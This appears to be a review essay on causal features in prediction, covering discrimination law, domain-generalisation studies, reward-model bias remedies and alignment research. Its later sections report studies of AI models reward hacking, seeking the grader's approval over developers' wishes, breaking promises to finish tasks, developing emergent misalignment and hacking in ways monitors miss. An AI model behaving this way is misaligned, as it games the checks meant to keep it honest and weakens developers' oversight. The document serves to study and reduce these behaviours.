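When an intervention doesn't change the decision, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a model represents gender in two places and marks an applicant down if either indicates a woman. Deleting one would change nothing, because the other is enough, and an auditor who knew of only one would wrongly clear the model. Nobody has a method guaranteed to find every representation of a concept in a large language model, so auditors can't yet use interventions to certify that a decision didn't depend on it.

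### What the law asks people to prove

In many lawsuits, a claimant needs to show only that a forbidden ground played a part. For example, an American worker who alleges deliberate discrimination must show that race or sex was a motivating factor, but it need not be the only one. A well-designed paired test or an admission in the model's written reasoning could supply that evidence.

British law can require the harder proof, because once a claimant establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the employer must show that it did not discriminate. The employer only has to show this on the balance of probabilities, so finding no changed decisions in 3,000 realistic pairs would be useful evidence for the defence, but plausible attributions would not.

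The European ban on predicting crimes *solely* from profiling or personality traits creates a different difficulty, because the accuser must prove an absence. To prove a breach, an authority has to show that the system used nothing else of substance.

Other rules concern the explanation itself. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. This requires fidelity, although the lender need not list every factor. The insurance commissioners request a "rational explanation" of each variable, which is closer to plausibility. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires neither fidelity nor plausibility. Its audits compare selection rates between groups, so a firm that hired the men who passed a test and the women who failed it could still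 show similar rates for both.

Gathering the evidence requires access. Only someone with the model's parameters can intervene on its activations, and companies often withhold its raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to that reasoning, since published figures come largely from the developers' own evaluations. A regulator needs only permission to submit applications to run paired tests. A rejected applicant usually has one application and one decision, and would need a court or regulator to order the test.

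## Do causal features predict better in new settings?

According to the argument from robustness, a model limited to causal features will be more accurate than other models when used in a new hospital, state or year. Nastl and Hardt tested this prediction on real data in 2024, and it failed in all 16 of their tasks. Their critics mostly accept the results but dispute the implications, because the theory predicts an advantage only under certain kinds of change.

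### Sixteen tasks and 42,000 models

Each task uses a table of data to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed, receives food stamps, votes or dies in hospital. Nobody deliberately added a shortcut to these data. The researchers trained models on records from some settings and tested them on records from a new setting.

Before training any models, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features into clear causes, arguable causes, anticausal features and the rest. The diabetes task had 4 clear causes, 13 arguable causes, 6 anticausal features and 2 others. The anticausal features were high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and health insurance. Nastl and Hardt then trained separate models on the clear causes, on the clear and arguable causes together, and on all the features. They used boosted decision trees, neural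 networks and methods designed for changing conditions, including invariant risk minimization (IRM), and tuned them only on data from the training settings. The main results come from 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate, or statistically tied for most accurate, in both the familiar settings and the new one. The models with the arguable causes also did at least as well as the models with only the clear causes in every task.

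The size of the advantage varied a lot. In the diabetes and unemployment tasks, accuracies in the new setting differed by at most about one percentage point, partly because a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right most of the time. In the income task, they differed by more than ten points. The conclusions held when the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

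The models with only the clear causes often had too little information to predict well. In seven tasks, they essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The models with all the features started out more accurate, and in seven tasks they also lost significantly less accuracy in new settings. The clear causes had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where the model was stable because it had learned almost nothing and predicted the same outcome for every patient.

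In all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting. This is surprising because models trained on anticausal features alone did no better in familiar settings than a model that always gives the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting.

A feature can improve predictions when combined with another feature even if it doesn't improve them alone. Suppose 10 percent of people have a disease, and two independent signs are each four times as common among the sick as among the healthy. A person with one sign has a 31 percent probability of having the disease, so the best yes-or-no answer is still "no". With both signs, the probability is 64 percent, so the best answer becomes "yes".

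Methods designed to find stable relations, such as IRM and risk extrapolation, did not help either. In all eight tasks with enough training settings to use them, they did no better than ordinary training with the clear and arguable causes.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why a model that uses all available features might predict well in new settings. If settings differ only in how common each combination of features is, the same prediction rule is best in all of them. A model that comes close to that rule in the setting where it was trained will also do well in the others, whether or not its features are causes.

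### Letting an algorithm find the causes

The researchers sorted the features by hand and could have made mistakes, so they also tried three algorithms that infer causes from data: invariant causal prediction, PC and FCI. PC and FCI build a causal graph by testing which variables are independent of each other once others are known, and FCI also allows for hidden confounders.

| Algorithm | Tasks tried | Tasks in which it named any cause |
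|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 6 | 1 |
| PC | 14 | 4 |
| FCI | 14 | 1 |

When the algorithms did identify causes, they identified very few, and some looked wrong. PC classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result. Models built on the features the algorithms identified as causes never beat models built on the hand-sorted arguable causes.

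Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so these exceptions don't support a rule of using only causal features.

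A later study, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026), examines separately whether the right features help and whether algorithms can find them. The researchers generated 3,450 artificial tasks with known causal graphs and no shift between training and test data. For each task, they identified the outcome's *Markov boundary*, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has these features, the others add no information about the outcome.

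Giving models the true boundary reduced their typical error by 35 percent for ridge regression, a simple linear method, but by only 4 percent for boosted trees, which already leave out many useless features. The benefit comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate. In a linear model with noise variance σ² and n training examples, each unnecessary feature adds roughly σ²/n to the error.

The gain was largest with hundreds of features, where the search algorithms ran out of time. One of them finished 9.4 percent of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. Two others could handle 200 features, but the subsets they found rarely predicted better than the full set except with simple methods such as ridge regression. Leaving out a feature that belongs to the boundary harms prediction more than including one that doesn't, because more data can reduce the harm from a useless feature but can't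 restore missing information. Algorithms that label a feature a cause only when the evidence is strong make the more harmful error of leaving out features that belong.

### Were the causes stable?

The minimax theorem for causal models assumes that the relation between the causes and the outcome is the same in every setting. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that Nastl and Hardt's tasks violate this assumption. They looked at how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between settings in three tasks where using all the features had helped most: income, public health coverage and voting.

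Several features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal were among the least stable. The relation of place of birth and race to income differed markedly between settings, as did the relation of age to public coverage. Many features outside the causal groups had relations to the outcome that hardly changed. A model with all the features could use those stable relations, so its success is unsurprising.

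Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders had distorted the relations. Nastl and Hardt themselves raise a third possibility, that a genuine cause can have different effects in different places. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee, but much less so in California.

To show when the theory does work, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome

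$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r+\text{noise}$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is the strength of the relation between **r** and y. In training, s was 1. When s was still 1 in the test, the model with all the features won. When s was −1, the model with x alone won.

The formula also shows how large a change has to be. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and B is the sum of the squared coefficients in **b**. The two models' mean squared errors are then

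$$\text{x alone: } 1+s^2B\qquad\qquad \text{all features: } 1+(1-s)^2B$$

so the model with all the features wins whenever s is above one half. The relation can lose almost half its strength before dropping **r** pays, and this threshold doesn't depend on B.

However, **r** appears in the equation that produces y, so on the usual reading those features are causes too. The simulation shows that relying on an unstable relation is harmful, and the result would be the same if **r** were a cause whose effect reversed.

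Machlanski and colleagues' reply explains Nastl and Hardt's results better than it rebuts them. They object that the original study did not check whether features were stable before calling them causal. But a designer who makes that check is selecting features for stability, and needs data from several settings to do it. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner, about as much as most designers could do. If that process yields features whose relations to the outcome are unstable, "use only causes" is poor practical advice, even though the theorem behind it is correct.

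### Hidden confounders that move

Reddy and colleagues trace the instability to unrecorded variables that affect both a feature and the outcome. Suppose a state's economic policies affect both household income and who receives food stamps, and nobody recorded the policies. Income may well influence who receives food stamps, but the relation between them will differ from state to state because the policies differ. A non-causal feature can then help by providing information about the policies.

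Take a hidden confounder U, a cause X and a third feature Z that neither influences the outcome nor results from it:

$$X=U+N_X,\qquad Y=X+U+N_Y,\qquad Z=U+N_Z$$

U and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 in training. The best model with X alone predicts 1.5X, and its mean squared error is 1.5. Adding Z lowers the error to 1.33. Now suppose the average of U rises by m in a new state. The errors become

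$$\text{X alone: } 1.5+\frac{m^2}{4}\qquad\qquad \text{X and Z: } 1.33+\frac{m^2}{9}$$

With m = 3, the error in the new setting is 3.75 without the non-causal feature Z and 2.33 with it. Z improves accuracy in the original setting and also cuts the error added by the move from 2.25 to 1. This benefit depends on Z keeping the same relation to U. If that relation reversed, Z would mislead the model about U.

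Reddy and colleagues trained five kinds of model on tasks from the same benchmark. The table gives each kind's average accuracy, in percent, in settings it was not trained on.

| Method | Clear causes | Clear and arguable causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group distributionally robust optimization | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
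| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Models trained on all the features beat models trained only on the clear causes with every method, by 2.7 to 7.1 points. But models trained on both clear and arguable causes did slightly better than those trained on all the features with three of the five methods. These figures are averages over random settings of each method, not tuned ones, so leads of about a point may disappear with tuning. With boosted trees, the most accurate method, using only the clear and arguable causes lowered accuracy by just 0.3 points compared with using all the features. A regulator who wants to exclude features with no plausible influence on the outcome can therefore expect a small loss of accuracy on data like these, provided the list of plausible causes is broad.

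The evidence that extra features help is stronger than the evidence that hidden confounders are the reason. Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of change between settings in eight datasets and found all four in each. Confounders that change between settings would produce this pattern, but so could other changes. Their estimates for the most relevant kind, a change in the relation between features and outcome, are also hard to believe. Seven of the eight are above 1.8, but a yes-or-no outcome can contain at most one bit of information. They asked a language model for examples of what the hidden confounders might be. The explanation is plausible and their simulations support it, but nobody has yet identified the confounders in these datasets and shown that recording them removes the advantage of non-causal features.

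*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the success of boosted trees to how boosting handles shifts in hidden confounders.

### Can the benchmarks reveal a harmful shortcut?

A test of robustness to shortcuts needs a new setting in which the shortcut fails. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks lack one. A sign of this problem is *accuracy on the line*, a pattern in which the models that do best in familiar settings also do best in new ones. If a shortcut failed badly in the new setting, the models that relied on it most would do best in the familiar setting and worst in the new one. Colored MNIST shows this reversed pattern, with ordinary training beating IRM under the training conditions but doing far worse than IRM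 when the colours switched.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions that a shift must meet to expose reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team checked image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another collection of datasets with shifts, and found accuracy on the line in many of them. Nastl and Hardt's tasks look similar, because the sets of features that did better in familiar settings also did better in new ones.

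So a tie between IRM and ordinary training on such a benchmark is little evidence of what would happen if a hospital changed its scanners. But if researchers follow the proposal and keep only the benchmarks on which shortcuts do harm, methods that avoid shortcuts will look good, and nobody will have learned how often harmful shifts occur. Natural benchmarks are evidence about that frequency, at least for the settings that people have recorded. Both kinds of test are useful, as long as people don't confuse how well a method handles harmful shifts with how often those shifts occur.

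Averages can also hide harm within a natural benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test data for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in the original setting had lower accuracy in the new one. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test examples. Because they selected the groups for this pattern, the size of the groups overstates how common the problem would be in a random sample. But the examples in a group resembled each other, which suggests that a model could fail consistently on a recognizable kind of case while its overall score improved.

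### Tests in which restriction wins

Restricted models have done better in some newer experiments, mostly where researchers controlled how the setting changed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) trained models on a version of Colored MNIST and tested them after changing the role of colour.

| Training examples | Ordinary training | IRM | Grey images (no colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
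| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

Removing the colour improved performance by 13 points with 500 examples but only 3 with 2,000. In this version of the task, more data provided most of the benefit of the restriction.

A reversal also does less harm when the training data contained one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a training environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy on the reversed images remained far below accuracy elsewhere when colour had its usual relation to the label in the added environment, but most of that gap closed when the relation was reversed there too.

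There is less clinical evidence. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added shortcuts to patient data and found that specialized methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was extremely strong in training and then reversed. Even in that case, the specialized methods did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models*, screened 1,761 articles and found only 18 that met their criteria. They call for comparisons of causal and data-driven methods on real datasets.

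Causal knowledge may be more useful for guiding which features to build than for filtering features out. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features for a model and uses an approximate causal graph to decide which combinations to try. When the researchers moved models from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018, the system kept between 91.4 and 95.2 percent of its original performance. In two of the three moves, a rival that built features from correlations alone did worse than a model with no added features. This is evidence from real differences in place and time that ignoring causal structure can hurt predictions, though the study did not compare using only causal features with using all features.

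Butler, Riley and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Machlanski's, also use causal models to work out what kind of shift a hospital faces before choosing a remedy (*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, 2026).

### The shift that decides the matter

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) use an example to show when causal features predict better. A model estimates skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. In a population with a different skin tone, one symptom shifts by t, measured in standard deviations of its noise, while the other keeps its relation to the disease. The table gives each model's mean squared error.

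| Change in the unstable symptom (t) | All features | Causes and the stable symptom | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Dropping the unstable symptom improves predictions once t exceeds about 1.2. Using only the causes predicts better than using all the features once t exceeds about 2.4, but it is never the best choice, because keeping the stable symptom always improves predictions.

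A model restricted to causal features therefore predicts better when a non-causal relation changes a lot, in a way the training data did not contain, while the relation between the retained features and the outcome stays the same. Even a large shift may not meet these conditions. If patients in a new hospital are much older but the disease works the same way, all the features remain useful. If a hidden confounder has changed, the causal features become unreliable too.

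A designer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can sometimes find out from a few labelled cases in the new setting. Kostin and colleagues show that the number of cases needed to choose between two candidate models grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in their error. When the shift is large, so is Δ, and a handful of cases can be enough. If Δ is too small to detect, choosing the wrong model adds little error. In simulations of the skin cancer example with a moderate shift, four labelled cases often led to a poor choice, and eight led to much better ones. Designers can use the method without discovering the causes first. In a test on gene activity, invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the features, so the researchers gave their procedure all 512 possible subsets to choose from.

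The pneumonia model is a harder case, because using it would have caused the shift. None of the 16 benchmark tasks includes this kind of change, because nobody used the tested models to make decisions. Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as one of two tasks where earlier research suggests causal methods could help. To collect a few labelled cases to check the asthma rule, a hospital would have had to send asthmatics home and wait to see who died.

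## Do restrictions keep AI systems aligned in new situations?

A model that stays accurate in a new setting may still behave badly there. A language model that writes software or answers email can keep all its skills but use them for something its developers never wanted. Researchers call a system *aligned* to the extent that it pursues what its developers and users intend. Some of them apply the argument about shortcuts to goals as well as predictions. If a model behaved well in training for an unintended reason, they expect it to keep behaving well only as long as that reason and the intended one lead to the same actions.

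*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two examples of right outputs for wrong reasons. One is the pneumonia network that recognized which hospital had taken an X-ray. The other is a program that Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 to play a platform game. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The program earned reward for reaching a coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as it had in training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the program kept its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

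In the training levels, running to the right earned the same reward as going for the coin, so nothing in the data favoured the coin. Adding levels with the coin in other places solves this, because a designer can easily build a level where the two goals conflict and reward the agent for pursuing the coin.

### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

Rewarding only good results may not be enough. In 2025 Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner showed this for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend. Their experiment had four steps:

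1. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which counted as a hack.
2. They added an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions. The model then hacked 28 percent of the time.
3. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only honest ones and checked them by hand. This left 146 examples.
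4. They trained the model on these examples with the encouraging instruction removed.

After training, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although every solution it had trained on was honest. A copy that trained with the instruction left in place hacked less. The first model's increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on only hacks, though that comparison is loose because the training on hacks kept the instruction in place.

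The reasoning that accompanied the solutions probably explains the effect. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. With the instruction removed, the model learned to bring up the tests unprompted. (Whether written reasoning reflects what drives an answer is a separate problem.) Training on the code alone would have helped test this explanation, since the effect should mostly disappear if the reasoning is responsible.

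The same examples had different effects on other models. GPT-4o hacked more after training on them, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. Perhaps models that already consider cheating learn less from the reasoning in the examples than from the honest endings. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

Azarbal and colleagues confirmed this result only on these problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why commercial models hack. The result is still good evidence that a perfect check on outcomes can leave bad reasons in place, and even strengthen them.

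*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how a trait can spread in reinforcement learning without earning any reward itself. In its simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. The researchers gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality but played no part in the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The changes closely followed the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is

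$$\Delta\bar s=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar w}$$

where s is the level of the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies an action's probability (up to a constant), and the bars mark averages.

Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 20 percent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, and each round of training multiplies an attempt's probability in proportion to its success rate. The share of attempts in which the model thinks about the tests rises to 23 percent after one round and 61 percent after ten. It would rise just as much if thinking about the tests didn't contribute to success but only accompanied another habit that did.

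### How length and flattery gain weight in a reward model

Developers often train language models to score well with a reward model, which has learned from human ratings. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates how a reward model comes to favor longer answers. A hidden variable, engagement, makes answers both better and longer. The ratings depend only on quality, but the reward model is given a noisy measure of quality along with the answer's length. As a result, ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53.

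A version with round numbers shows where the weight comes from. Let quality and length each equal engagement plus independent variation, let the measure Ĉ equal quality plus noise, and let all of these sources of variation have variance 1. If the rating is twice the quality, the best linear prediction from Ĉ and length L is

$$1.2\,\hat C+0.4\,L$$

A long answer is a sign of engagement, so Ĉ has probably underestimated its quality. If Ĉ measured quality perfectly, the weight on length would be zero.

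Including length in the score is correct for predictions about answers people have already written, since leaving it out would raise the mean squared error from 2.40 to 2.67. But three units of padding raise the score as much as one unit of measured quality, so a language model trained on the score learns to pad, and length then stops being a sign of quality. The asthma rule had the same defect, because acting on its prediction would have destroyed the pattern behind it.

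Fokoué's causal version removes the influence of length from both the quality measure and the ratings, and gives length a weight of about zero. That result depends on knowing that length has no effect on what people want. Flattery is harder to exclude this way. Some raters may score an answer higher *because* it flatters them. Flattery would then be a cause of the rating, and a reward model limited to causes would keep it. Developers who object to flattery are judging that it should not be an admissible ground.

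### Three causal remedies

Designers of reward models have tried to correct these weights by changing the training data, the model's internal representation or the loss.

Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the data used to train a reward model. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in answers to a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The reward model trains on the resulting pairs, and on pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and should receive equal scores. The designers don't have to name the irrelevant features, but they rely on the language model to identify the relevant ones.

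In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the internal representation of an answer into two parts. Their method, CausalRM, calculates the reward from the "causal" part only. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can carry, and another training term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

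Researchers tested CausalRM by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. A model could identify the preferred training answer 80 percent of the time by choosing the one with the phrase and guessing at random when both or neither had it. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. On familiar kinds of question, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for an ordinary reward model than after training on clean data, and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM.

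CausalRM cannot guarantee that the features it labels causal are causal. Its training objective depends only on the answers and the recorded preferences, so it can favor putting a phrase that predicts the preferences in the causal part, even if the phrase is spurious. The case for CausalRM therefore rests on its results. Language models trained with it solved 89.6 percent of unfamiliar mathematics problems, against 83.1 percent with an ordinary reward model. However, a competing method without the causal split reached 88.5 percent, so the split may contribute little to that gain.

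Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the question was. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the question from an answer. Each question in its training data has four answers in different styles, so that features of style tend to average out. The reconstruction error s then enters the reward model's loss:

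$$-\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r+k(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

Here r is the reward model's score, c marks the answer people chose, the subscript r marks the one they rejected, σ is the logistic function and k sets the strength of the correction. Suppose k is 1 and the two answers have equal scores. If the chosen answer's error is one unit lower than the rejected one's, the pair's influence on the model is 0.73 instead of the usual 0.5. If it is one unit higher, the influence is 0.27. The model thus learns less when people rejected the answer more closely tied to the question.

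The decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7 percent of the time. It did no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, so it can supplement human ratings but can't replace them. It also had trouble with safety, because refusing a harmful request looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by too much.

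| Remedy | What it changes | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | The training pairs | Up to 5.4 percent higher average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers |
| CausalRM | The internal representation | 2.6 points higher accuracy than an ordinary reward model on unfamiliar mathematics, and a much smaller loss from the planted phrase |
| Causal decomposition | The loss | Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent |

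The studies used different models and data, so the table can't rank the methods. The gains on standard benchmarks are modest. The planted-phrase test gives better evidence for restriction because it shows what happens when a feature associated with high ratings in training stops being informative.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about alignment with *concept ablation fine-tuning*, a method they tested mainly on *emergent misalignment*. Some language models fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, even though the training data contain no such answers. The models apparently learn something broader than how to write insecure code.

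Casademunt and colleagues looked for directions in the models' activations that represented undesirable concepts. During fine-tuning, they set each activation's component along these directions to zero. With this edit, using the concept can't lower the training loss, so the model has to fit the data another way. The method reduced malicious answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on. The researchers did not change the training data or use examples of the unrelated questions.

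This supports the idea that limiting what a model can base its decisions on during training can change how it behaves in other situations. Someone still has to find the right directions and recognize what they represent. The tests also involved narrow fine-tuning tasks rather than the long reinforcement learning that produces a commercial model.

A related method deals with cheating ("reward hacking") during reinforcement learning. If developers penalize every hack that an automated monitor detects, a model may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the detected hacks but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent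 hacks the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task.

### Pleasing the grader works in every environment

Both methods require someone to identify the bad concept or behaviour. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to avoid this by keeping the features that predict the outcome in the same way in every training environment, but those may be the wrong features to keep for alignment.

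During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to work out what the grader will reward and then do that, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect reward is hacking, but it isn't seeking reward, because it has no concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking. It behaves as intended, but would have less reason to do so if it believed nobody was checking.

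Suppose the intended behaviour earns the higher mark in 95 percent of coding tasks but only 80 percent of writing tasks, because the grader makes more mistakes about writing. Pleasing the grader earns the higher mark in every task of both kinds. IRM looks for relations to reward that stay the same across kinds of task, so it would favour pleasing the grader over the intended behaviour. This is an inference from IRM's criterion, not an experimental result.

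A rule of "causes only" would do no better.

`intended behaviour → grader's verdict → reward`

The grader's verdict directly causes the reward, so pleasing the grader is a causal and invariant basis for the model's decisions. It is illegitimate because the developers don't want it to be the reason for the model's behaviour.

The coin game was easy to fix because designers could move the coin and still reward the program for reaching it. Here, the grader determines the reward in every training environment. If the developers find that it makes mistakes and replace it with a more careful grader, the model is then rewarded for matching the new grader's verdicts. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about adding more varied training examples. A model that correctly anticipates the grader gets a high reward on those too, so training cannot penalize its strategy.

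A restriction on training could help a model reason about unfamiliar problems and still let it learn to please its grader. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) describes a method for teaching language models to reason, in which each problem is rewritten as a question in mathematics, medicine, law and science. During training, each version pulls the model's parameters up or down. The method averages the four pulls on a parameter and multiplies the result by exp(−0.5V), where V is their variance, so the update shrinks when the versions disagree. Pulls of 3, −1, 3 and −1 average 1, but their variance is 4, so the update shrinks to 0.14. If all four pulls are 1, the update stays at 1. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems reached 79.4 percent, against 65.1 percent with ordinary training. The method seems to help models reason, but if a similar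 one were used in reinforcement learning, a pull towards pleasing the grader would be the same in every subject, so the method would not shrink it.

#### Why varied training may favour it

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a single goal that applies in all contexts may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more circumstances. To illustrate how large this advantage could be, suppose each of 20 rounds of training doubles the weight of any strategy that succeeded in that round, and a model starts out 10,000 times as likely to use a habit suited to the task as to reason about the grader. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies double 20 times and the ratio stays the same. If there are four kinds with five rounds each, each task's own habit doubles only five times, while reasoning about the grader, which works on every task, doubles 20 times and ends up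 about three times as likely as the habit.

The example assumes that both strategies succeed equally often and that reasoning about the grader transfers completely between kinds of task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test arguments like these.

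If the toy models are right, varied training environments expose a shortcut that works in only some of them, such as running to the right, but strengthen one that works in all of them.

#### Evidence from o3

To find out whose wishes a model follows, Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described a grader that rewards one behaviour and a developer that prefers the opposite. Another copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

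$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where R is how often the model shows behaviour f, and the subscripts give what the grader G and the developer D prefer. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a model might infer that the developer wants the same thing. The researchers also trained three models to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

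They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
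| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing raised the model's odds of breaking a promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The size of the growth varied from test to test.

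This is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning, because the researchers changed the supposed reason and the behaviour changed too. But the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) also failed to replicate the effect when it compared versions of an open model, Olmo 3, from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

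Developers might be able to remove the model's concept of the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The lower reward could mean that the model lost a way to cheat, or that it lost information it needed to understand the task. Developers would have to find out which explanation is right before adopting the method.

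### Limiting the routes to reward

A designer can also restrict how a model may gain reward without restricting its information. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives* for this in 2022. The designer marks as "delicate" any part of the world that the system should not use as a means to an end. Training then counts only the reward that an action produces by routes that avoid that part. Path-specific fairness applies the same idea to the influence of a protected attribute.

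Take a system that recommends articles and gets a point for each click, with its readers' opinions as the delicate part.

`article → clicks` and `article → opinions → clicks`

If a is the article and S(a) the opinions it leads to, the usual objective is the expected reward E[R(a, S(a))]. The path-specific one is

$$E\big[R(a,S(a_0))\big]$$

where S(a₀) is what readers' opinions would have been under some harmless baseline choice a₀. Suppose balanced articles get five clicks today and five tomorrow. Inflammatory articles get four today, but they make readers angrier, and angry readers click nine times tomorrow. The usual objective prefers the inflammatory articles by 13 to 10. With opinions held at the baseline, they would get only four clicks tomorrow as well, so the balanced articles win by 10 to 8.

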